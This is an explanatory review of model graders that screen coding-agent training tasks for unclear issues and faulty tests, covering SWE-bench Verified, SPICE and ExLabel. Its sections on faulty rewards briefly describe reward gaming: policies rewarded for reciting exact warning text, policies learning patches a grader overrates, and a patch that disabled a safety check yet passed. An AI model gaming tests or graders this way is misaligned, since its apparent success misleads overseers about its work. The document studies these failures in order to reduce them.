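# Model graders in place of human screeners for coding tasks: issue clarity, test adequacy and training at scale

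## Coding tasks as training data, and how people screened them

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a software project until it has a change to submit. One standard way to train such agents is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Many of the tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub, a code-hosting website, and the reward comes from running software tests. When a task's description is vague or its tests are faulty, the reward is wrong and the model learns from the error.

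In 2024 OpenAI paid programmers to look for such faults by hand. Training collections have since become too large for people to read, and developers increasingly use other language models, known as model graders, to check them.

### From a GitHub issue to a reward

GitHub users report bugs and request features by posting a written description, called an issue, on the project's page. To resolve it, a programmer submits a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into *SWE-bench*, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing models. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after applying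 the rest of each pull request, and kept only those in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

A task in this format consists of an issue text, a snapshot of the repository (the project's files before the fix), a human-written reference fix (the gold patch), and tests. The model receives only the issue and the repository. In SWE-bench, the average issue is 195 words long and the average repository has 438,000 lines of code, while the reference fix changes about 33 lines.

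There are two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is applied, so they check whether a patch (a proposed code change) resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. A SWE-bench task has nine fail-to-pass tests on average, though most have just one.

Training on such tasks commonly uses an all-or-nothing reward. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a patch 1 if it passes every test of both kinds and 0 otherwise. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this the standard recipe and propose partial credit instead, still based only on test results, with more weight on the tests that few patches pass.

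The reward enters training at two points. Song and colleagues first fine-tune their model on recorded attempts by stronger models, and they throw away every attempt with a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy, meaning the model in training, makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the others:

advantage of attempt *i* = *R*ᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (*G* − 1)

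Here *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward and *G* is the number of attempts, which was four in their runs. If one attempt in four passes, it has an advantage of 1 and each of the others has −1/3. Training then pushes the policy toward whatever the passing attempt did differently. If all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task.

### What a faulty task does to the reward

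Datasets modeled on SWE-bench usually accept a task after checking only that the old code fails the tests and the reference fix passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves only that at least one patch can earn the reward. Other correct patches may still fail, and wrong ones may pass.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) prints in full the best-known bad task, scikit-learn-14520, which comes from a Python library for machine learning. A user noticed that one of the library's text-processing functions accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it. The user linked to two lines of code and asked whether they had missed something. A programmer reading this cannot tell whether the behaviour is a bug, or whether the maintainers would want to make the setting work, remove it, or keep it with a warning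 that it has no effect.

The maintainers chose to add a warning, and the hidden test checks its exact wording. To pass, a patch must include the text "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a second sentence about the parameter's removal in version 0.24. The maintainers agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model never sees. A model therefore gets 0 if it makes the setting work instead, or if it adds the right warning in its own words.

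The issue here is unclear, because a developer cannot work out from it what a correct fix must do, and the test is over-strict, because it rejects correct fixes. These faults can also occur separately. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a task from the Django web framework, django-15869, whose issue clearly states which feature to deprecate and what should replace it, but whose test again requires an exact warning message that the issue does not contain. When an issue is vague, the reward depends partly on luck, because the model has to choose among several readings and the tests accept only the one the maintainers had in mind.

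An over-strict test does more harm when a few attempts pass it than when none do, because a task that no attempt passes only wastes computing time. Zhang and colleagues show this with a task from SWE-Gym, a widely used training collection. The issue calls for a deprecation in the pandas data library, and the test requires the maintainers' exact warning sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced that sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. By the comparison rule above, training then favoured reciting the sentence over fixing the issue. In 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged, at least one test rejected a reasonable fix.

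Weak tests make the opposite error and accept wrong or incomplete fixes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task, django-10973, about passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but the original test uses a password that is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion pass it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports a cruder patch to the mathematics library SymPy, where a safety check raised an error on valid input. The patch switched the check off in that situation, which also let invalid input through, and still passed the tests. In training, weak tests put patches like these among the examples to imitate and give them full reward.

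### OpenAI's screening of 2024

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, and it suspected that impossible tasks were lowering the scores. It hired 93 software developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the benchmark. OpenAI's own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them to build onboarding tests that every candidate had to pass. Three developers then rated each task separately.

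OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* put the rater in the model's position. The rater reads only the issue text, without following links or reading the discussion below it, and judges whether an experienced engineer who could not ask questions would know what to do. The rater looks at the reference fix and the tests only after this judgment, then decides whether all reasonable solutions would pass the tests. For each answer, the rater must give a severity from 0 to 3 and a written explanation of at least 100 characters.

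| Severity | Issue clarity | Test adequacy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful fix requires | The tests accept every possible correct fix | Keep |
| 1 | There are gaps, but a sensible reading exists | The tests accept most correct fixes and may reject unusual ones | Keep |
| 2 | The issue is vague and a successful fix is hard to picture | The tests reject some perfectly reasonable fixes | Discard |
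| 3 | The request is almost impossible to understand without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue | Discard |

The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as their example of severity 2 for the issue and severity 3 for the tests. Raters also estimated how long a fix would take, stated their confidence, and could flag any other major problem.

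OpenAI took the highest of the three scores as a task's label, so one rater's objection was enough to remove it. If each rater wrongly objected to one sound task in ten, independently of the others, this rule would remove 27% of sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably overzealous, but accepted the loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained. That trade is sensible for a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, but it makes the labels less clearly suitable as a standard for a grader that decides which tasks to keep for training, especially because the three raters often disagreed.

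The raters flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an unclear issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems. At least 31% of all tasks must therefore have had both faults, or at least four-fifths of those with an unclear issue. This overlap makes sense, since a detail missing from the issue does the most harm when a test checks for it. OpenAI kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the long ones as it could and choosing the rest at random.

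OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 16% of tasks on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase could come from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks with the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

This procedure largely missed weak tests, which wrong solutions can pass. Raters were asked whether reasonable solutions would pass the tests, which identifies over-strict tests. Apart from the words "too broad" at severity 3, the scale did not cover weak tests, so a rater who noticed that wrong solutions might pass could report it only under "other issues". Later papers call the same scale "test coverage", which misleadingly suggests that it measures how thoroughly the tests check a fix. Weak tests remained in SWE-bench Verified after this screening. Wang and colleagues estimated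 from a hand-checked sample that about 11% of the passing patches they studied were wrong. Yu and colleagues had a language model write stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents; the new tests rejected just under 20%. A later OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified found that many over-strict tests had also got through.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) repeated this screening for tasks in seven other programming languages. Its 68 outsourced annotators followed OpenAI's guidelines while 14 engineers checked their accuracy, and 1,632 of 2,456 tasks passed. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. The causes it listed again include over-strict tests, underspecified prompts and tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

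### Why people cannot screen training sets

In *SPICE*, Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025) tried to apply OpenAI's rubric to training data themselves. Seven software engineering researchers labelled 840 SWE-Gym tasks in seven weeks, with two raters per task. The work took about 882 hours, or a little over an hour per task, and everyone on the team reported burnout. They estimated that OpenAI's labelling campaign cost more than $170,000, or about $100 per task.

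*SWE-rebench* (2025), one of the smaller current collections, has 21,336 tasks, and screening them at that price would cost about $2.1 million. A large company could pay that. *SWE-Universe* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an automated pipeline that produced 807,693 tasks. Screening those would cost around $81 million and take some 850,000 hours, more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. These estimates may be too low, because raters have to learn each project before they can judge its tests. Bhatia and colleagues needed up to two hours whenever they switched to a new project. OpenAI's raters covered 12 projects, whereas the SWE-rebench tasks come from 3,468.

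### Two jobs for a model grader

A language model can serve as a screening grader or a reward grader. Like OpenAI's developers, a screening grader reads the issue, the reference fix and the tests once, before training, and decides whether to keep the task. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) builds such a filter into its collection process and calibrates it against human-verified labels. A reward grader scores each attempted fix. Song and colleagues use one that reads a patch together with the tests and predicts the test report without running anything. They then submit the patch with the best average prediction. With eight attempts per task, this raised their model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 61.4% to 70.8%. Such scores can also serve as the reward in training, alone or combined with test results.

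Each training run by Zhang and colleagues used 512 tasks and produced 10,240 attempts, so a screening grader would have had 512 verdicts to give and a reward grader twenty times as many. A screening grader that lets a bad task through spoils the reward for every attempt at that task, but the policy can't influence its verdict, which is fixed before training starts. A reward grader's mistake affects only one attempt, but if its scores feed back into training, the policy can learn to produce the kind of patch that the grader overrates.

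### Measuring a screening grader

Screening is a detection problem, and the thing to detect is the flawed task. Take a collection of 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are flawed, and a grader that flags 80:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound tasks | 20 | 880 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are flawed, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of flawed tasks that the grader flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The other 20 flagged tasks are sound but wrongly discarded, and they make up 2.2% of all sound tasks. Many papers call these "false positives", but in this field the phrase can also mean a wrong fix that earns a reward.

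F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a grader cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, poor precision) or by flagging only the task it rates most likely to be flawed. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which may not suit training. A developer with 800,000 tasks can discard many sound ones, while every flawed task left in keeps distorting the reward.

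Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when flaws are rare. The grader in the example is 94% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. Real test sets can be more lopsided. In the Python set that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* uses for issue clarity, 18 of 300 tasks are underspecified, so a grader that approved every task would be 94% accurate.

Precision also depends on the share of tasks that are flawed. If half of the 1,000 tasks were flawed, and the grader still caught 60% of them and discarded 2.2% of the sound ones, its precision would rise from 75% to 96%. Precision and F1 scores therefore do not carry over between datasets with different shares of flawed tasks.

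## The case that model graders can replace human screeners

After seven weeks of labelling coding tasks by hand, Bhatia and colleagues concluded that "extremely high accuracy was not the primary requirement" for such labels. They cared more about applying one standard to every task, keeping labelling cheap enough for a whole training collection, and being able to read why a task got its label. They built SPICE, a model grader, to meet these aims.

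On this view, a filter is worth using if the tasks it keeps are better than the tasks that went in, even if it misses some flaws. Perfect labels are unattainable, since experienced developers using the same rubric often disagree about the same task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* points out that wrongly discarding a task only makes the collection smaller.

Models also have practical advantages. If a rubric turns out to be wrong, developers can rewrite the prompt and relabel the whole collection, whereas it would have been impractical for OpenAI to ask 93 programmers to start over. A model can also explain each of 20,000 labels, so anyone who doubts a label can check the reasoning behind it.

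This assumes a model can learn what OpenAI's raters meant by an unclear issue or an over-strict test. Developers have tried training a model on the labels, putting the raters' reasons into a prompt, and letting the model look up lessons from similar tasks that people have labelled.

### Training a model on the labels

In *SWE-rebench*, developers at the cloud company Nebius fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, on OpenAI's labels, from which they made more than 3,800 examples. In each example, the model sees an issue, the reference fix and the tests, and gives one verdict, on either the issue's clarity, the tests, or whether the fix would take more than an hour. The developers held out a quarter of the data, with 413 examples for each verdict, to compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

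| | Flawed examples | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Recall on flawed, original | Recall on flawed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue clarity | 84 of 413 | 80% | 79% | 26% | 20% |
| Test adequacy | 180 of 413 | 60% | 67% | 12% | 42% |

Training helped the model identify flawed tests. The original model approved nearly everything and caught only about 22 of the 180 flawed examples, while the fine-tuned model caught about 76. The fine-tuned model also wrongly discarded more sound tests, about 35 of 233, up from 7. Training did not help the model identify unclear issues. It caught about 17 of 84 after fine-tuning, slightly fewer than before, and its 79% accuracy is about what a grader would get by approving every issue.

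The developers attached these scores to all 21,336 tasks as metadata instead of deleting any tasks based on them, leaving the filtering to whoever trains on the dataset. One task that they print in full comes from the Python library typedflow. Its issue opens with the complaint "The new syntax doesn't work" and explains little more. The grader gave the issue a 3, the worst score on OpenAI's scale, and the tests a 1. Someone training a model can drop this task for its unclear issue or keep it to have more data. A mediocre grader does little damage in this role because nobody has to follow its scores. The dataset's successor, *SWE-rebench V2*, does discard tasks based on its grader's judgments.

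### SPICE: a checklist, a map of the repository and three votes

Bhatia and colleagues refined the prompt without changing the model's weights. To find out what raters look for in an issue, they chose 20 issues on which all three of OpenAI's raters had agreed, five for each severity from 0 to 3. They gave the raters' written explanations to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to find recurring reasons, such as missing context, vague language or no way to reproduce the bug. These reasons became a checklist in the prompt. The team tested and revised the prompt on the same 20 issues, then excluded them from every later test. Worked examples often confused the model, so the final prompt has none.

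Judging tests takes more context, because whether a test is fair depends partly on the code around it. SPICE uses Aider, an open-source programming assistant, to condense the repository into a map of its main classes and functions and the inputs each accepts. In a large project, Aider ranks the parts by relevance and includes only as much as the model can read. SPICE also points Aider to the files that the reference fix and the tests change. The model then scores the tests from 0 to 3 and explains the score. For any score above 0, it must also give a counterexample, such as a valid patch that the tests would reject. A second, smaller model extracts the number from the answer.

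SPICE makes each judgment three times and takes the majority verdict, or the median if there is no majority. This reduces some of the randomness in the model's answers, and is similar to OpenAI's use of three raters per task.

For their main test, Bhatia and colleagues ran SPICE on 110 tasks with OpenAI labels, ten from each project that had enough. They treated the majority view of the three raters as correct, which is a milder standard than OpenAI's rule that one rater's objection removes a task.

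| Model inside SPICE | Accuracy on issue clarity | Accuracy on test adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 79.6% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 32B, run locally | 76.8% | 43.2% |

GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, did best on issues and worst on tests. SPICE's default settings therefore use it for issues and DeepSeek Reasoner for tests, which gives the headline figures of 87.3% and 68.5%. These are probably slightly too high, because the team chose the models on the same 110 tasks used to calculate them. Bhatia and colleagues instead treat the figures as lower bounds, since the human labels contain mistakes.

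A second check partly supports them. Four members of the team reviewed SPICE's labels on 48 tasks, with two reviewers for each task and a third to settle disagreements. They accepted 93.5% of the issue labels but only 60% of the test labels. SPICE therefore did better on issues, and worse on tests, than its agreement with OpenAI's raters suggested. But the reviewers saw SPICE's verdict and explanation before giving their own opinion, which may have swayed them. Bhatia and colleagues advise using the test labels only with human review.

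Two findings from the review make the weak result on tests less worrying. SPICE tended to be too strict, marking some simple but valid tests as inadequate, which does less harm to a training set than being too lenient. Its three runs also disagreed more when the label was wrong. Krippendorff's alpha among the runs (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was 0.45 where the reviewers accepted the verdict on the tests and −0.059 where they rejected it. A developer could keep the labels on which the runs agree and send the others to a person. But the pattern rests on only about 19 rejected labels, and Bhatia and colleagues do not report how many errors such a rule would catch.

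SPICE's explanations are much longer than the human raters', averaging 420 words for tests against the raters' 58. The median similarity in meaning between the two sets of explanations was 0.72 for issues and 0.74 for tests, where 1 would be identical. That is weak evidence of good reasoning, because any two texts about the same bug have a lot in common. Stronger evidence comes from the reviewers, who reported that even when a label for the tests was wrong, reading the explanation let them find and correct the error quickly.

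Bhatia and colleagues also compared SPICE's verdicts with the success of coding agents on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SPICE marked the tests of 52 tasks as inadequate. Of 25 leading agents, 32% had solved the median task in that group, compared with 44% for the median task among the other 198. One would expect this gap if some of the 52 have overly strict tests that OpenAI's raters missed, but SPICE may simply have marked down the harder tasks.

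The team then labelled 6,802 tasks from 291 projects in SWE-Gym and published them as SPICE-Bench. SPICE rated 58.5% of the issues clear and 49.2% of the tests adequate. A total of 2,164 tasks (31.8%) passed both checks, more than four times the number in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI kept almost the same share of its tasks, but under its stricter rule, so SPICE would not necessarily keep the same ones.

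### What a model's labels cost

Bhatia and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10 with a model and about $100,000 with people, but other figures in their paper suggest a higher cost for the model. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. The cost table is based on 9,486 input tokens for the tests and the issue together, while the paper reports a median of 75,000 for one judgment of the tests alone. At the table's prices, 75,000 tokens would bring the cost to about $16 per 1,000 tasks. Another passage gives the cost as $0.51 per task, or $510 per 1,000, but this is probably a slip for 0.51 cents.

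*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* independently measured SPICE's costs by running it with three newer models. Judging the tests of a Python task took 42,000 to 44,000 tokens, far more than SPICE's cost table allows for. Judging both the issue and the tests cost about $9 per 1,000 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, $11 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and $36 with Qwen3.8-27B. In a larger run on 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, SPICE with Luna cost $38.42, or $7.68 per 1,000.

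So $5.10 is too low, but even at $36, a model is more than 2,500 times cheaper than human raters. At $7.68, screening all of SWE-Universe would cost about $6,200, against around $81 million for people. Screening is also cheap compared with what follows it. Having a model attempt all 5,000 SWE-rebench tasks cost $1,681, so a filter that removes even a few percent of them first saves more than it costs.

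ExLabel, the grader that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* proposes, costs about as much as SPICE. Screening the same 5,000 tasks with it cost $35.21, which apparently excludes the one-off cost of preparing it. Letting a coding agent explore each repository cost more, at $57.46 with Anthropic's Claude Code and $85.04 with OpenAI's Codex.

### ExLabel: lessons from earlier labels

SPICE applies the same checklist to every task. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* argues that a fixed rubric is too general for unusual cases, whereas human raters draw on the cases they have already judged. ExLabel imitates that experience with a bank of written lessons, which starts empty and grows as a model works through tasks that people have labelled.

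For each labelled task, the model first summarises the type of problem, its cause and what the tests check. ExLabel then retrieves the ten lessons whose tasks have the most similar summaries, comparing both words and meaning. The model picks the three most useful lessons, reads them, and predicts whether the task is flawed and why.

In the reflection step that follows, the model compares its prediction with the human label and the rater's explanation, then writes a new lesson. The lesson contains a general understanding of the case, the principles that lead to a correct verdict and, if the prediction was wrong, the mistake. For example, the model had accepted a test from the Python library xarray that requires an exact error message. It then wrote in its lesson that such a test could reject valid fixes with different wording, and recommended looser matching where the exact words are not essential.

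The model then updates the bank by adding the new lesson, modifying an old one, or deleting one that the new case contradicts. The aim is to keep the lessons general, since a separate rule for every past task would be of little use for new ones.

When the labelled tasks run out, ExLabel uses the finished bank on unlabelled tasks. The model summarises the new task, retrieves three lessons in the same way and gives its verdict.

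The Django task django-15869 shows how a lesson can help a model grader. Its test requires a deprecation warning with exact wording. Without lessons, the model treated the match between the test and the warning in the reference fix as a sign of a good test. SPICE found the relevant files but still judged the test fair. Codex and Claude Code found other Django tests that check exact warnings and concluded that the wording was intended behaviour. ExLabel retrieved a lesson about tests that reject reasonable alternatives and flagged the task. The other graders had enough of the code to find the problem, but they did not consider whether a developer could have known the wording.

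### Results on SWE-TQ

Bhatia and colleagues did not publish the human-labelled tasks on which they tested SPICE, so *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduces a new dataset, SWE-TQ. It combines OpenAI's labels for Python tasks with the Multi-SWE-bench labels for seven other languages, and includes only tasks on which every rater agreed. Of these tasks, 2,983 have labels for issue clarity and 2,572 have labels for test adequacy. For test adequacy, ExLabel learns from the older tasks and is tested on the newest fifth. For issue clarity, it is tested on a random 30% of the tasks, because the newest fifth contained only ten unclear Python issues.

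Two of the researchers also removed tasks whose labels broke OpenAI's rules. In some, raters had called the issue clear although essential information was behind a link, and in others they had called the tests adequate although the tests required an error message that was not in the issue. This removed 34 Python tasks from the issue set and 148 from the test set.

Both steps make SWE-TQ easier than real screening. Requiring unanimous labels leaves out borderline tasks. The cleaning removes tasks on which a grader would have lost points for flagging an exact error message, which ExLabel learns to do.

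The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages. In each cell, the first number is how many flawed tasks the grader caught, and the second is how many sound tasks it wrongly discarded. The test labels use OpenAI's scale and Multi-SWE-bench's copy of it, so "flawed" mostly means that the tests are too strict.

| Exam | Model | Model alone | SPICE | ExLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python tests (56 flawed, 109 sound) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 / 3 | 50 / 26 | 52 / 23 |
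| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 / 0 | 15 / 9 | 42 / 17 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 3 / 1 | 46 / 27 | 39 / 7 |
| Tests in other languages (62 flawed, 286 sound) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 / 9 | 43 / 136 | 37 / 86 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17 / 22 | 19 / 60 | 19 / 28 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 10 / 10 | 32 / 108 | 19 / 22 |
| Python issues (18 unclear, 282 clear) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 / 16 | 18 / 81 | 11 / 7 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 / 46 | 18 / 55 | 7 / 2 |
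| | Qwen3.8-27B | 6 / 0 | 14 / 21 | 11 / 5 |
| Issues in other languages (26 unclear, 547 clear) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 13 / 111 | 19 / 243 | 9 / 32 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 / 147 | 17 / 178 | 9 / 36 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 8 / 26 | 11 / 121 | 9 / 13 |

The best results for model graders are on Python tests. Luna alone caught only 4 of the 56 flawed tasks, so it was nearly useless as a filter. With ExLabel, it caught 52 and wrongly discarded 23 of the 109 sound tasks, for a precision of 69%, a recall of 93% and an F1 of 0.79. The share of flawed tasks fell from 34% before screening to about 4% among the tasks Luna kept with ExLabel.

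Most of that improvement does not depend on the bank of lessons, however. Luna with SPICE caught 50 flawed tasks and wrongly discarded 26 sound ones, and on an exam of 165 tasks the small difference from its ExLabel result could easily be chance. The bank made a large difference with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which caught 15 flawed tasks with SPICE and 42 with ExLabel, but wrongly discarded 8 more sound ones with ExLabel. With Qwen3.8-27B, ExLabel caught fewer flawed tasks than SPICE but wrongly discarded 7 sound ones instead of 27.

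SPICE and ExLabel both had a lower F1 in the other languages than in Python, whichever model they used. On test adequacy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with ExLabel barely beat the same model alone: it caught two more flawed tasks, wrongly discarded six more sound ones, and raised F1 from 0.337 to 0.349. With Luna, Codex had an F1 of 0.389 against ExLabel's 0.400, and wrongly discarded 25 sound tasks while ExLabel discarded 86. ExLabel had learned from about twice as many labelled tasks in these languages as in Python, so a shortage of examples does not explain its lower scores.

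ExLabel has the highest F1 in all twelve rows of the table, but F1 may not match what a developer needs from a training set. On Python issues, SPICE with Luna caught all 18 unclear ones but wrongly discarded 81 of the 282 clear ones. ExLabel caught 11 unclear issues and wrongly discarded 7 clear ones. A developer with tasks to spare might reasonably prefer SPICE, despite its F1 of 0.31 against ExLabel's 0.61. But filtering can remove most of a dataset. On the 5,000 tasks from SWE-rebench, SPICE flagged 4,124 and ExLabel flagged 3,276.

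Further experiments with Luna suggest that ExLabel helps mostly because it turns labels into general statements, even if those statements are brief. Luna caught only 7 of the 56 flawed Python tasks when it was given the three most similar labelled tasks instead of lessons. When it was given lessons without the parts about successes and mistakes, its F1 fell only from 0.79 to 0.72.

ExLabel also needs relatively few human labels. With a fifth of the labelled history, about 400 tasks, its F1 was 2.7 to 67.3 points higher than that of the model alone across the four exams. At $100 per task, 400 labels would cost about $40,000, and the same labels could be used to screen a collection of any size. More labels did not always help. On issues in other languages, F1 was lower with 60% of the history than with none, though that exam contains only 26 unclear issues, so its score can move a lot.

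### Stronger models and a narrower question

These experiments used inexpensive models. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two more capable models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked them only about over-strict tests. The graders see the issue and the tests but not the repository or the reference fix, so that they don't judge other solutions by how closely they match that fix.

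The prompt has the model judge whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write after reading the issue but not the tests. The model lists each requirement in the tests and marks it as settled by the issue, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For each open requirement, it describes a reasonable fix that would fail. It then scores the task from 1 to 4. A 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message. A 4 means that they check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function. Aggarwal and Hu flag a task only if both models give it a 3 or a 4.

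After the prompt was developed on 138 tasks, a pair of model graders scored 206 others once. The pair flagged 100 of 112 over-strict tasks (89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (4%). They caught 65 of 67 tasks that OpenAI's raters had rejected, and 35 of 45 SWE-bench Pro tasks that auditors had later repaired because the tests were too narrow. The four mistakes are debatable, because in each case both models identified something that the tests require but the issue leaves open, such as a fixed order for a list.

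These were clear cases. All three of OpenAI's raters had objected to the tests in the 67 rejected tasks. For the sound tasks, all three had approved the tests, and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved the task. How well the graders do on borderline tasks is unknown. Stronger models and a narrower question are the more likely reasons Aggarwal and Hu's graders did better than Luna, which caught just 4 of 56 in SWE-TQ without help. Easy cases alone cannot explain the gap, because SWE-TQ also contains only unanimous labels. The elaborate prompt does not explain it either, since Aggarwal and Hu's graders still caught 54 of 75 over-strict tasks in the development set with a single paragraph of instructions, against 61 with the full prompt. Nobody has separated the effect of the models from that of the question, since Aggarwal and Hu ran no other grader on the same tasks.

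Their results also support the claim that models judge consistently. Running the same prompt a second time changed the pair's verdict on only 6 of 138 tasks. The two models agreed on 91% of the 206 test tasks, a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which include borderline ones, kappa was 0.61. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.80 between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. In the same study, two people checked 45 of the flagged test conditions without knowing the models' verdicts, and both upheld 33.

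Two models can agree while making the same mistake, and whether they agree can also depend on which models are chosen. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 17 of the 94 sound tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair. Requiring both to object is an easy safeguard for a developer who does not know in advance which model is more reliable.

The strongest argument for model graders is that they find flaws people have missed. Aggarwal and Hu ran their pair of graders on SWE-bench Verified, where human raters had approved every task, and it flagged 117 of the 500, or 23%. SPICE had marked the tests as inadequate for a similar share, 21%, of its sample of 250. The 30 best agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was still more than 50 percentage points among tasks of the same estimated difficulty.

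## The case that model graders miss too many flawed tasks

When most tasks are sound, a grader can be accurate overall and still miss most of the flawed ones. Model graders have so far done best at detecting over-strict tests and much worse at detecting unclear issues.

Accuracy is a misleading measure of the grader that Nebius trained for *SWE-rebench*. Of the 413 validation issues, 329 had the label "clear", so approving every issue would score 79.7%, slightly more than the trained grader's 79%. On task difficulty, the untrained model scored 68%, less than the 76% it would have scored by labeling every fix as taking less than an hour.

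The developers also report a weighted F1, which calculates F1 separately for clear and unclear issues and averages the two in proportion to their numbers. This measure penalizes approving everything, because a grader that never flags an issue has an F1 of 0 on the unclear ones. Approving every issue would give a weighted F1 of 0.71, against 0.76 for the trained grader and 0.77 for the untrained one, so the model does get some information from the issue text. The gain over approving everything is larger for tests. Approving every test would score 56%, with a weighted F1 of 0.41, while the trained grader reached 67% and 0.65.

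These gains look small when the labels are used as a filter. Dropping every issue the trained grader flags would remove about 17 unclear issues and 19 clear ones, lowering the share of unclear issues from 20% to 18%. Filtering tests the same way would lower the share of flawed tests from 44% to 34%.

SPICE's 87.3% accuracy on issue clarity should also be compared with the score of a grader that approves every issue. If a fifth of SPICE's issues were unclear, as in the SWE-rebench examples, that grader would score 80%.

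### Recall on issue clarity

*SWE-rebench V2* reports the most extensive public test of clarity graders, which its developers ran to choose a filter for their own pipeline. They compared five prompts, eight model settings and three ways of using one or more judges, and scored each against OpenAI's labels for 1,699 issues. Under OpenAI's rule, which uses the highest of the three raters' scores, 38.3% of the issues (about 651) are underspecified, so a grader that approved every issue would be 61.7% accurate.

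The first prompt in the table comes from the original SWE-rebench and the second from SPICE. "Verified" is OpenAI's rubric, adapted for a model. For "Verified+", GPT-5.2 rewrote those instructions and added advice. "Verified-E" also gives the judge the reference fix and the tests. The judge for all five prompts appears to be gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, since its scores with the Verified prompt are identical in both comparisons.

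| What varied | Setting | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | SWE-rebench (original) | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| | SPICE | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| | Verified | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| | Verified+ | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| | Verified-E | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Model (Verified prompt) | gpt-oss-120b | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| | gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
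| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| | MiniMax M2.1 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
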